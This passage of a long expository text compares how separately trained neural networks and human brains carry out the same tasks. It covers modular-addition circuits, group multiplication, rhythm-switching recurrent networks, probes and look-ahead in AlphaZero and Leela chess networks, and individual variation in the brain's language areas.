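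Removing circles showed the difference most clearly. With only one circle left, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% of sums right, and it got none right for pairs a certain distance apart. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. The ordinary network needed only three circles to get every sum right, and its accuracy with fewer did not depend on the distance. Both complete networks were perfectly accurate, but the mistakes each made with circles removed could be predicted from its method.

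When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks switched from mostly pizza to mostly clock, and wider networks switched at a higher strength. Some networks seemed to use one method on some circles and the other on the rest. Other methods are possible too. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

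### Combining shuffles

Adding hours on a clock means making one rotation after another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used this idea to test whether networks share methods across a whole family of tasks. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations where doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the collection, and every operation can be undone. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form a group. The network receives two shuffles and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other.

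A rotation can be written as a 2 × 2 table of numbers, and multiplying two such tables gives the table for the combined rotation. Every finite group has a limited list of basic ways to write its operations as tables with this property. For shuffles of five cards, one of these ways records only whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, as 1 or −1. Two others use 4 × 4 tables. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks convert both inputs into tables, multiply them, and choose the answer whose table best matches the product. The clock method is the special case in which the tables are rotations.

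They examined networks of two designs on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all the networks used this method. But when they trained one design 50 times on five-card shuffles, the resulting networks differed in which tables they learned and how many. Most often a network used two kinds, typically the even-odd one and one of the 4 × 4 ones, but some used more. They took this as evidence for weak universality and against the strong form.

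Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same network design on the same task but described a different algorithm, in which most hidden units track a single card. A typical unit adds two numbers, one that depends on where the first shuffle sends card 5 and one that depends on which place the second shuffle moves into first position. The numbers cancel exactly when those places are the same, which puts card 5 first. The unit's activation is then zero, so a nonzero activation means that card 5 is not first. A second unit with the signs reversed covers the cases where the sum is negative. Together, the 25 combinations of card and place identify the resulting shuffle.

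Researchers disagreed here about what one kind of network does, so the dispute isn't evidence that networks differ. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both accounts had missed. The tables that Chughtai and colleagues identified swap around a small set of points in the network's weights. For five cards, these can be five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, one for each card. Multiplying tables and tracking cards are therefore two partial descriptions of the same process.

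Wu and colleagues also tested their explanation by writing a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a given network without trying every input. If the explanation is wrong or leaves much out, the guaranteed minimum is low. With their explanation, the program ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on five-card shuffles. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. It is unclear whether the other 55% use a different method, since untidy weights could also make the guarantee low.

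### When two methods count as one

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, also challenge the distinction between clock and pizza. They argue that both are versions of one scheme, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only one number is in both groups.

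A prime such as 59 can't be split up like this, but circles provide a rougher version. A hidden unit tuned to one frequency is active for numbers that lie near each other on that circle, so its activation narrows the answer to a fuzzy group. A few frequencies together single out one number. McCracken and colleagues prove that *m* randomly chosen frequencies are enough, with probability at least *ρ*, to give the right answer a lead of more than *δm* over every wrong one if

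*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(*π*/*δ*) − 1),

where *n* is the number of possible answers and the highest possible score is *m*. For an even chance of a lead of one-tenth of the maximum, 4 frequencies are enough for 59 numbers and 8 for 5,900. The frequencies that they counted in trained networks grew in the same slow, logarithmic way.

In clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention, nearly every first-layer unit fitted the same formula before the ReLU step, one wave in the first number plus one wave in the second. McCracken and colleagues compare the remaining differences to those between two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. The common scheme describes how the networks find the sum, in less detail than "clock" or "pizza" does. It can't belong at Marr's level of what problem is solved, where McCracken and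 colleagues place it, because any two networks that add correctly agree at that level.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the pure clock does not occur in practice. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza networks and looked at all the first-layer units that shared a frequency. If attention had already added the angles, the inputs to these units should trace a circle, but in both networks they filled a disc, as midpoints do. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the units also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, whichever kind of attention the network had.

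This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network begin in the same way. It doesn't explain why their outputs behaved so differently in Zhong and colleagues' tests, and networks that start from the same disc may still process it differently. Another design, which keeps the two numbers' points side by side instead of adding them, produced a torus (the surface of a ring) rather than a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same kind of solution because adding the coordinates in pairs turns the torus into the disc. But that step can't be reversed, since 7 + 8 and 8 + 7 have separate points on the torus and share one on the disc. Simplifying one shape into another doesn't show that they are equivalent, because any shape can be reduced to a single point.

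A method can also look different only because researchers describe it in unsuitable terms. Networks that multiply modulo 113 seemed to need almost every frequency, unlike networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is the second power and 6 is the third. Multiplying 2 by 6 gives 12, which leaves a remainder of 5, the fifth power. Labelling each number by its exponent therefore turns multiplication into addition. Under these labels, the networks use few frequencies and their method reduces to the one for addition.

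Whether clock and pizza are one method depends on how much detail a description includes. Both put numbers on circles, combine them and pool the evidence from several frequencies, but they combine the numbers differently. Neither the general description nor the more detailed one is wrong. The general one predicts how many frequencies a network will learn, but only the detailed one predicts that a network reduced to a single circle will fail on numbers nearly opposite each other on it. If two networks would make different mistakes once damaged, a description that treats them as the same has left out something about how they work.

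### Comparing methods without writing them down

All these comparisons required someone to work out each method first, which took years even for addition. Sun and Toneva propose a test that skips this step. They treat a method as the set of all networks that could carry it out, and count two methods as equivalent if their sets are the same. To measure how far two methods are from equivalence, they take the distance from each network in either set to the nearest network in the other, and use the largest of these distances.

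Here too, the answer depends on how detailed the description of a method is. If it specifies every weight, any two different networks use different methods, whereas if it specifies only the inputs and outputs, all networks that give the right answers use the same one. Sun and Toneva therefore define equivalence only relative to a chosen level of detail.

To compare networks P and Q, the researchers alter parts of P that don't affect its performance on the task, which produces a variant that uses the same method. They check whether P's hidden patterns are closer to the variant's or to Q's, judging closeness by how well a linear rule predicts each set of patterns from the other. They repeat this many times, including with P and Q swapped. If a network's own variant is closer in a fraction *q* of the comparisons, the score is 1 − |2*q* − 1|. The score is 1 if *q* is one-half, because the other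 network is then indistinguishable from a variant, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

The test almost perfectly separated the two broad types of procedure in the 600 networks built to check lists of numbers. Scores averaged 0.01 between sorting networks and duplicate-finding networks, and 0.43 within the group of four sorting procedures. But the 100 networks for each procedure were all variants of one hand-written original, which may partly explain their high scores with one another. Networks written independently for the same procedure would be a harder test.

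Sun and Toneva also applied the test to the task of supplying the recipient's name, for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia. Scores averaged 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. These scores agree with the earlier findings, but models in a family also share their training data and much of their design, and either could make their hidden patterns alike. Two of the Pythia models also matched particular GPT-2 models better than expected, and Sun and Toneva can't explain why. The test still requires some interpretation, because researchers must already know which parts of each network the task doesn't need.

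### Switching rhythms

The clock and pizza methods appeared in networks with different designs. Testing whether chance alone can lead to different methods requires networks that differ only in their seeds, like those whose circuits varied in size. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 such networks. Each had 100 units that fed back into one another, so their activity continued after the input stopped. A brief pulse indicated which of four rhythms to produce, from slow (4 to 7 cycles per second) to fast (30 to 50), and the average activity of all the units had to oscillate in the chosen rhythm's range. All 20 networks learned to do this.

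The networks switched rhythm in three ways. In the first, different units take over the oscillation. In the second, largely the same units keep oscillating, but the average activity shifts across the whole network, which changes the frequency at which the network tends to oscillate. In one run that Yamaguti and Nakamura analysed, the two fastest rhythms shared most of their main units. Oscillations of 27.7 cycles per second grew around one level of average activity, and oscillations of 34.4 cycles per second grew around the other. In the third way, units keep their own oscillations but change their timing relative to one another, so that some frequencies cancel out in the average and others no longer do.

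Some features recurred in every run. Training also set how quickly each unit could change its activity, and the quickest units drove the fast rhythms. When the researchers held the quickest 10% of units at their average activity, the two faster rhythms almost disappeared in the typical network. When they held the slowest 10% instead, the fastest rhythm kept 96% of its power and the second fastest kept 79%.

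Other features varied from run to run. The correlation between how strongly each unit took part in the two fastest rhythms ranged from 0.46 to 0.92, so some networks used nearly the same units for both, while others divided the work more between different units. Networks with more quick units tended to divide it more, although the evidence is weak (correlation 0.45, *p* = 0.048). Yamaguti and Nakamura describe this variety as degeneracy, biologists' term for different structures being able to do the same job.

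The 20 networks can't be sorted into three types, because one network can combine all three mechanisms. The detailed analysis of the shift in average activity also covers only one run, so nobody knows how often each mechanism contributes most. Training rewarded the networks for keeping their output within the right range of frequencies, but did not specify its strength or exact frequency. Two networks could both succeed with noticeably different outputs, so some of their internal differences may come from differences in output rather than in method.

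## Two systems trained to play chess

Chess players have spent centuries naming what matters in a position, from pinned pieces to safe kings. Researchers can therefore test whether separately trained chess networks represent these same features, even if nobody can match the units in one network to those in another.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search program explores sequences of moves, favoring moves with high probabilities, and uses the network's estimates to evaluate the positions it reaches. After exploring 800 sequences, it chooses a move, usually one it has explored often.

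AlphaZero plays against itself in this way, without using any human games. Training moves the network's probability for each move closer to the share of explorations that move received, and its estimates closer to the games' actual results. The improved network then guides the search in later games.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, studied AlphaZero's neural network without its search. They trained the network for a million steps and repeated the training from several seeds. The network has 20 blocks of layers, and after each block it holds 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Every run uses the same squares, a shared layout that most networks lack, so the numbers for e4 in one run can be compared with those for e4 in another. The 256 numbers can be in a different order in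 each run, but they can't differ by an arbitrary rotation, as they can in transformers, because AlphaZero applies ReLU to them after every block.

### Reading chess concepts out of two runs

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose developers wrote its scoring rules by hand, including those for king safety and material (the pieces each side has). They wrote 116 more themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops or faces mate in one move.

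For each concept, they trained a probe on the activations after every block, at many points in the network's training. The probe predicts the concept as *w*·*z* + *b*, where *z* is the list of 16,384 activations, and a penalty keeps most of the weights in *w* at zero. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe turns this sum into a probability. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions.

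Many concepts were hard to read from the input or from an untrained network, but became readable after about 32,000 training steps. Accuracy typically rose over the first ten blocks and then levelled off. From training step 64,000 onwards, a probe on the tenth or any later block could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. When McGrath and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second run, they found "remarkable consistency in the development of concepts".

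This agreement is informative because the two runs learned from different games. But each probe is fitted to its own run, so the probes would score equally well even if the runs spread a concept over different units. The agreement therefore shows that the same information becomes readable at similar points, though the networks may encode it differently.

The shared design also partly explains why both networks compute the same things at similar depths. Each block combines information only from nearby squares, so the network needs several blocks to follow a bishop along a whole diagonal. In the first block, the researchers found a pattern that tracked diagonal moves of three squares or fewer. Any network with this design has to compute long-range threats in later blocks than short-range ones. The training procedure also partly determines when the network learns something. McGrath and colleagues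 expect that standard openings would appear earlier or later if newer networks took over the self-play games at a different rate.

They also measured what each type of piece is worth to AlphaZero by predicting its estimate of the result from how many more of each type one side had than the other. After 128,000 training steps, the average values over three runs came close to the conventional ones, in which a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Material affected the estimate early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility became important later. Before seeing the other results, Kramnik studied games between versions saved at different points in one run and described a similar order. He thought the version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it judged material better, and that later versions improved mainly in king safety.

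Piece values describe AlphaZero's output, and no part of the network needs to store the number nine for a queen. Similarly, the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a chess program that brings its queen out early, though no line of its code needs to tell it to. The rules of chess make queens valuable, so strong programs can all treat them as valuable even if they work differently inside.

### Four runs and one opening

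The runs did not agree about every move. In the Ruy Lopez opening, which begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, White's bishop attacks a knight. Black can reply by bringing out the other knight (3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence) or by attacking the bishop with a pawn (3...a6). Experts now rate these replies about equal. McGrath and colleagues report the probabilities that four fully trained networks gave to Black's replies:

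| Training run | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

Every run strongly favours one of the two main replies, although a network might be expected to divide its probability between them if they are equally good. Self-play probably magnifies small early differences, because the search explores favoured moves more often and the network then learns to copy the search. In the journal version of the study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) take the split between runs as evidence of "multiple paths to chess mastery".

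But the split is weak evidence that the networks differ much inside. When two moves are nearly equal, a tiny difference in how a network evaluates them can decide which one it favours. McGrath and colleagues probed two of these four runs but don't identify which two, so we can't tell whether runs with opposite replies develop concepts in similar ways.

The runs were more alike in how widely they spread their probability over White's first move. Entropy measures this spread as −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each move. An untrained network gives the 20 possible moves about the same probability, so its entropy is about 4.32 bits. After training, three runs had entropies of 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 moves. Runs with similar entropies can still favour different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, for example, runs 1 and 2 have similar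 spreads but nearly opposite preferences.

### Stockfish and AlphaZero divide the work differently

Comparing AlphaZero with Stockfish 8 is harder, because Stockfish 8 has no hidden units to compare with AlphaZero's. Stockfish has used a neural network only since 2020. Even their evaluations are hard to compare, because they have to handle different positions. Suppose Black has just captured White's queen and White can capture Black's queen in return. Counting the pieces at this point would suggest that White is losing badly. Stockfish's scoring rules don't need to correct for this, because its search looks further ahead when an exchange is unfinished. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of the exchange, so its network has to account for the recapture.

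One probe's errors support this explanation. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. AlphaZero's activations evidently reflected the coming capture, although Stockfish's score did not. These cases show that a probe's errors can come from a difference between two programs as well as from a bad probe, but twelve extreme cases can't establish how much the network looks ahead in general. A fair comparison of the programs' methods would have to include their searches, since each search makes up for what the evaluation leaves out.

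### What a network represents and what it uses

A probe can find information in a network whether or not the network uses it. For example, probes could read Stockfish's score for the balance of different piece types from AlphaZero's early blocks but not from the last one, and the score had almost no influence on the network's estimate of the game's result. A probe may also detect something that tends to accompany a concept rather than the concept itself. Finding out what a network uses requires an intervention, as it does with attention heads in language models.

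In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did this with Leela Chess Zero, a program that builds on AlphaZero's approach. The version they studied is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer, and a separate list of activations for each square. They used the network without search.

In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook mates on h4. To test whether Leela's choice of the knight move depends on the later rook move, Jenner and colleagues slightly changed the position, for instance by adding or removing a piece, and copied the activations for a single square from the changed position into the original. Across their puzzles, when they copied the activations in layer 10 for the square where White's second move lands (h4 in the example), the odds of the right first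 move fell by enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Excluding this square, the first move's destination and the altered square, even the most influential of the remaining 61 squares would typically have lowered 50% only to about 37%.

A head in layer 12 often carries information from the later move's destination square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one attention weight in this head to zero had an effect large enough to turn a 50% probability of the correct move into 18% or less. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. A probe could also identify White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of Leela.

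These interventions show that Leela sometimes uses look-ahead, but not how often. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. They followed only one line of play in each. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that Leela processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines.

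Even information that a network uses may not decide its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. The look-ahead was still working, and removing the same attention weight again made the winning move less likely. But the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, while many of the solutions required a sacrifice. When the researchers changed activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

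Two networks could therefore share a look-ahead mechanism and still play different moves if their later layers give different weight to safety. Sandmann and colleagues found that later layers override solutions in several Leela networks, but they tested the cause in only one.

### Networks with other designs and aims

Leela's mechanism can't have an exact counterpart in AlphaZero, which has no attention heads. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads in Leela that follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks, so a single layer can connect distant squares. AlphaZero has to pass the same information across the board in steps. Both networks do some look-ahead, but the evidence doesn't show that they do it the same way. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke Leela's calculations into simpler components and found signs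 of parallel reasoning that fit the design of its output stage, which is another hint that a network's design shapes its method.

Networks with the same design can be trained for different purposes. *Chessformer* (2026) presents a design shared by Leela-CF, which plays to win, and Maia-3, which predicts the moves people make. Maia-3's features cover many familiar chess concepts, and researchers can trace each feature's activity to particular squares. Comparing these features with Leela-CF's would help separate the effects of design from those of training. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes a head in a small Maia-3 network that suppresses aimless knight moves. This head has a different function from Leela's knight heads, which follow where a knight can go, so the fact that both involve knights is not enough reason to match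 them.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested how a network copes with unfamiliar positions. They studied a transformer with 270 million weights that had learned from Stockfish's evaluations. It plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level, but plays much closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions with six concepts, such as control of the centre. Probes trained to detect these concepts in ordinary positions were less accurate on the Chess960 positions. For knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away), the accuracy of one type of probe fell from 83.6% to 72.4%.

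Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts. The fall in playing strength suggests that much of its skill depends on familiar positions, but the probes are weaker evidence. In their summary, they report a drop of 10–20%, but across the three types of probe and six concepts their figures fall by only 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, averaging 7.6. Some of this drop could come from the probes themselves, which may have learned patterns that accompany a concept only in ordinary chess. Still, two networks of equal strength in ordinary chess could differ widely in Chess960, much as image networks that agree on familiar photographs disagree on altered ones.

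### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero may also use concepts that people have no name for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for some and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations such that

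*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at each step, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations along the better and worse lines. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute weights, so that it would involve few units.

Many such directions are useless or already familiar to people. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and then choose better moves in new positions. They also required that activations from AlphaZero's own games describe the direction better than activations from human games did.

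Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles that illustrated these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
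| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Some of the improvement may have come from easier puzzles or from learning to expect unusual moves, and no comparison group studied unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

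The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, and nobody matched AlphaZero's units to their neurons. If they did learn the concepts, that would show that a person can come to make similar choices, but not that the person's brain represents the positions as AlphaZero does. The test with the earlier version of AlphaZero doesn't show that separate runs share these concepts, because the student and teacher were two stages of the same system.

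### The levels at which chess networks can be compared

Researchers can compare any two chess networks by their strength, their moves and their estimates of who is winning. They can also compare which chess concepts a probe can read from each network, because a concept such as "the queen can be captured" is defined by the board position, not by either network's units. Two AlphaZero runs look much alike by these measures, although separate runs can choose different replies in the same opening.

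Researchers need to intervene on networks to compare their methods. If two networks keep separate activations for each square, researchers can disturb the same square in both and see whether the same moves become less likely, even if only one network uses attention. Leela would be a good place to start because its developers publish many trained networks. If the effects matched, that would be better evidence of a shared method than matching probe results, but it wouldn't show which units in the two networks correspond. McGrath and colleagues examined what single units respond to in one trained AlphaZero network, which can't show whether another training run has the same units.

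## The brains of people who speak the same language

Researchers can read every weight in a chess network, but they can't measure the strength of every synapse in a speaker's brain. A synapse is a junction where one nerve cell, or neuron, passes signals to another, and its strength is the brain's nearest counterpart to a weight. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. In 2024 Shapson-Coe and co-workers published a map of one cubic millimetre of one patient's cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which contained about 150 million synapses. Nobody has compared two living speakers synapse by synapse, so the evidence that their wiring differs comes from coarser measurements in people and finer ones in animals.

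According to Nautilus' *No Two Human Brains Are Alike* (2022), human brains vary up to twofold in size, and researchers can tell identical twin babies apart by the folds of their cortex. But two brains could fold differently and still work alike, so to learn which tissue a person uses for language, researchers have to disturb it or record from it.

### Stimulating the brain during surgery

Surgeons who remove a tumour or treat epilepsy often wake the patient during the operation. They apply a small electric current to one spot on the cortex after another while the patient names pictures. If the patient repeatedly fails while a spot is stimulated, the surgeon treats that spot as essential for naming and tries to spare it.

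In 1989 the neurosurgeon George Ojemann and co-workers reported the results of stimulating the brains of 117 patients aged 4 to 80. They found that the sites essential for language were small patches of one or two square centimetres, usually one in the frontal lobe and one or more in the temporal or parietal lobe. The exact positions varied a great deal between patients. *Language Mapping Using Stereo Electroencephalography* (Aron, Jonas and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 21% of the patients, stimulation found no essential frontal site at all. When Ojemann's study appeared, textbooks placed language in two large regions of the left hemisphere, Broca's area in the frontal lobe and Wernicke's area further back. Ojemann called the classical Wernicke's area "clearly an artifact" of combining sites from different patients, since the essential sites of a single patient rarely covered it.

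Failing to find a site where stimulation blocks naming is weak evidence that the patient has none, because the surgeon can reach only the cortex under the opening in the skull. In *Stereotactic probability and variability of speech arrest and anomia sites* (2016), Chang, Breshears and colleagues stimulated 1,768 sites in 102 patients with brain tumours. The current blocked naming at 94 sites, in only 34 patients. The other 68 patients could also name pictures, so they must have used tissue that the surgeons did not reach or that a brief current could not disable.

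A site in an unusual place is better evidence. In eight of these patients, stimulation stopped speech at a site outside the usual frontal region, higher up in the frontal lobe in six and in the temporal lobe in two. But disease may explain part of this. Patients with atypical sites for speech or naming were much more likely than the others to have a tumour in Broca's or Wernicke's area (odds ratio 7.2, 95% confidence interval 1.7 to 31). Their language areas may have moved as the tumour grew.

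In *Picture naming* (2026), a study of 66 people with epilepsy, stimulation disrupted naming at between 1 and 15 sites per person. These counts don't show how much people differ, because doctors placed the electrodes where each patient's epilepsy required and tested between 4 and 61 sites per person.

Stimulation also can't show how the neurons within a site are connected. The current disrupts all the neurons in a patch at once, and perhaps others connected to them at a distance, and the surgeon learns only whether naming fails. Two patients with an essential site in the same place could still have very different connections there.

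### Finding each person's language areas

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which can be used in healthy people, detects the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. It measures them in small blocks of the brain called voxels. In *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010) used voxels of about 3 × 3 × 4 millimetres, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. They scanned 37 right-handed native English speakers, who read sentences such as "The dog chased the cat all day long" and strings of pronounceable nonsense words. They classed a voxel as language-responsive if it was more active for the sentences than for the nonsense words.

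To compare people, the researchers warped every brain scan to fit a standard template. No voxel in the template responded to language in more than 18 of the 25 volunteers in the first two experiments. A conventional map of the group's average response covered only 34.8% of the voxels that responded in individuals. Yet the responses fell in similar general places, and the researchers identified 13 regions that each appeared in at least 80% of the volunteers. These regions also responded more strongly to sentences in 12 new people and when the volunteers listened instead of reading, though a few results were borderline.

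Within these regions, the fine pattern was stable in each person but differed between people. Fedorenko and colleagues found that the voxel-by-voxel correlation averaged 0.52 between two halves of one person's data and 0.10 between different people's data. Measurement noise lowers both figures. If two people had the same underlying pattern, the correlation between them should also be about 0.52. Dividing 0.10 by 0.52 roughly corrects for the noise, and raises the similarity between people only to about 0.2.

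This comparison matches voxels by position, which is like matching the hidden units of two networks by index number. The low correlation shows that the same spot does different things in different people. One person's patterns might still correspond to another's after a translation, which this comparison doesn't test.

Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data*, repeated the exercise with 806 people. About 78% were native speakers of English and the rest spoke it proficiently. For each person, they marked the 10% of locations in the brain that most preferred language to a degraded version of it, such as nonsense words. They then calculated, for each location in a standard brain, the share of people for whom it was marked. They aligned the brains in two ways, by position in three-dimensional space and by the folds of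 the cortex:

| Alignment | Highest overlap, left hemisphere | Highest overlap, right hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Position in space | 82% | 64% |
| Folds of the cortex | 90% | 80% |

The 82% overlap at the best location is strong agreement, because the overlap would be about 10% everywhere if people's language areas lay in unrelated places. But that location still fell outside the language areas of 18% of people. Better alignment raises the overlap, so part of the apparent disagreement comes from the method of matching one brain to another.

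Marking the top 10% of voxels in everyone also hides differences in the size of the language network. Lipkin and colleagues also counted the voxels in each volunteer's left-hemisphere language regions that passed a fixed statistical test. The middle half of the volunteers had between 1,197 and 2,594, and the full range was 0 to 4,887. A restless or sleepy volunteer can produce a weak signal, so a count of zero doesn't mean that someone had no language network.

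Researchers can also find the language network without a language task, by looking for areas whose activity rises and falls together. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* used this approach to identify a language network in each of five more volunteers. All five had the network's main frontal and temporal regions. Some smaller regions were less consistent. One appeared in four of the volunteers, and two others appeared in three. *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities*, which covers many brain networks in more than 9,900 people, also describes networks with similar general locations but "vast" differences in layout between people.

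Because of these differences, knowing where a piece of a person's brain tissue falls on a standard map is no substitute for testing what it does in that person. *The Extended Language Network* (2026) located language-responsive tissue separately in each volunteer and found language-selective regions in 95 of the 380 areas of a detailed brain atlas.

### Language without a left temporal lobe

The hemisphere that mainly processes language can also vary. *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (2026) notes that in some healthy people the language areas are on the right or equally on both sides, with no effect on their linguistic ability.

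A more extreme case is a woman known as EG, who lacks a left temporal lobe, probably because of a stroke before or around birth. She learned of it at 25, when doctors scanned her brain while treating her for depression. She has an advanced professional degree and learned Russian as an adult. Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues (2022), in *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language*, tested her language and scanned her brain when she was 54 and 57. The only problem she reported was being a "terrible speller". She got 90% of the items right on a vocabulary test and 99% on a grammar test, and scored in the 98th percentile for verbal intelligence. She also scored 97.6 on a test for aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, on which a score below 93.8 suggests the condition.

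Her language network is in her right hemisphere. Tuckute and colleagues compared it with the left-hemisphere language networks of 145 other people. Her frontal areas responded within the normal range, and her temporal areas responded more strongly than usual.

The mirror image is incomplete, however. In most people, the non-dominant hemisphere also responds to language, but more weakly. In Lipkin and colleagues' data, the typical right-hemisphere response was about a third as strong as the left. EG's left frontal lobe is intact, but it showed no response to language in either session. It did respond to difficult arithmetic, so the tissue works. Tuckute and colleagues infer that frontal language areas need temporal ones on the same side to develop. One case can't establish this as a general rule, since the early damage could have affected the frontal lobe in other ways.

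In *The cerebellum specializes for language*, Wang, Tuckute and colleagues (2026) examined EG's cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that also takes part in language. Most people's cerebellum responds to language more on the right, opposite the dominant hemisphere. EG's responded more strongly on the left than those of 73 of the 74 comparison volunteers. The pattern on her left side correlated at 0.67 with a mirror image of the standard atlas, compared with an average of 0.49 for the volunteers' right sides.

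One 14-year-old girl was born without a left hemisphere but has no language impairment. Her right cerebellum, which normally works with the left hemisphere, still responded to stories in a nearly typical pattern, with a correlation of 0.72. Large parts of the usual layout can therefore appear even when the brain develops without much of the tissue that normally supports language.

EG's scores show that two people can reach the same broad level of skill with very different anatomy. But most adults do well on these tests, so the tests can't show that her language is the same as anyone else's in detail. Similarly, fMRI can't show whether her right temporal lobe works as a typical left one does. A voxel's signal roughly tracks the total activity of its neurons, so it could be the same even if the neurons performed different computations.

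Experience can also change what a brain region does. According to Nautilus, the visual cortex of people blind from birth responds to braille and spoken language, which hardly activate it in sighted people. Two speakers of the same language can therefore differ even in the broad set of regions that respond to a sentence.

### One rhythm from many circuits

In animals, researchers can study the strengths of single connections rather than only whole brain regions. The best-studied case is a cluster of neurons that moves the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Part of it produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron, PD, LP and PY, fire in a repeating sequence. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* describes the standard model as having one cell of each type and seven synapses, all of which suppress the cell that receives the signal.

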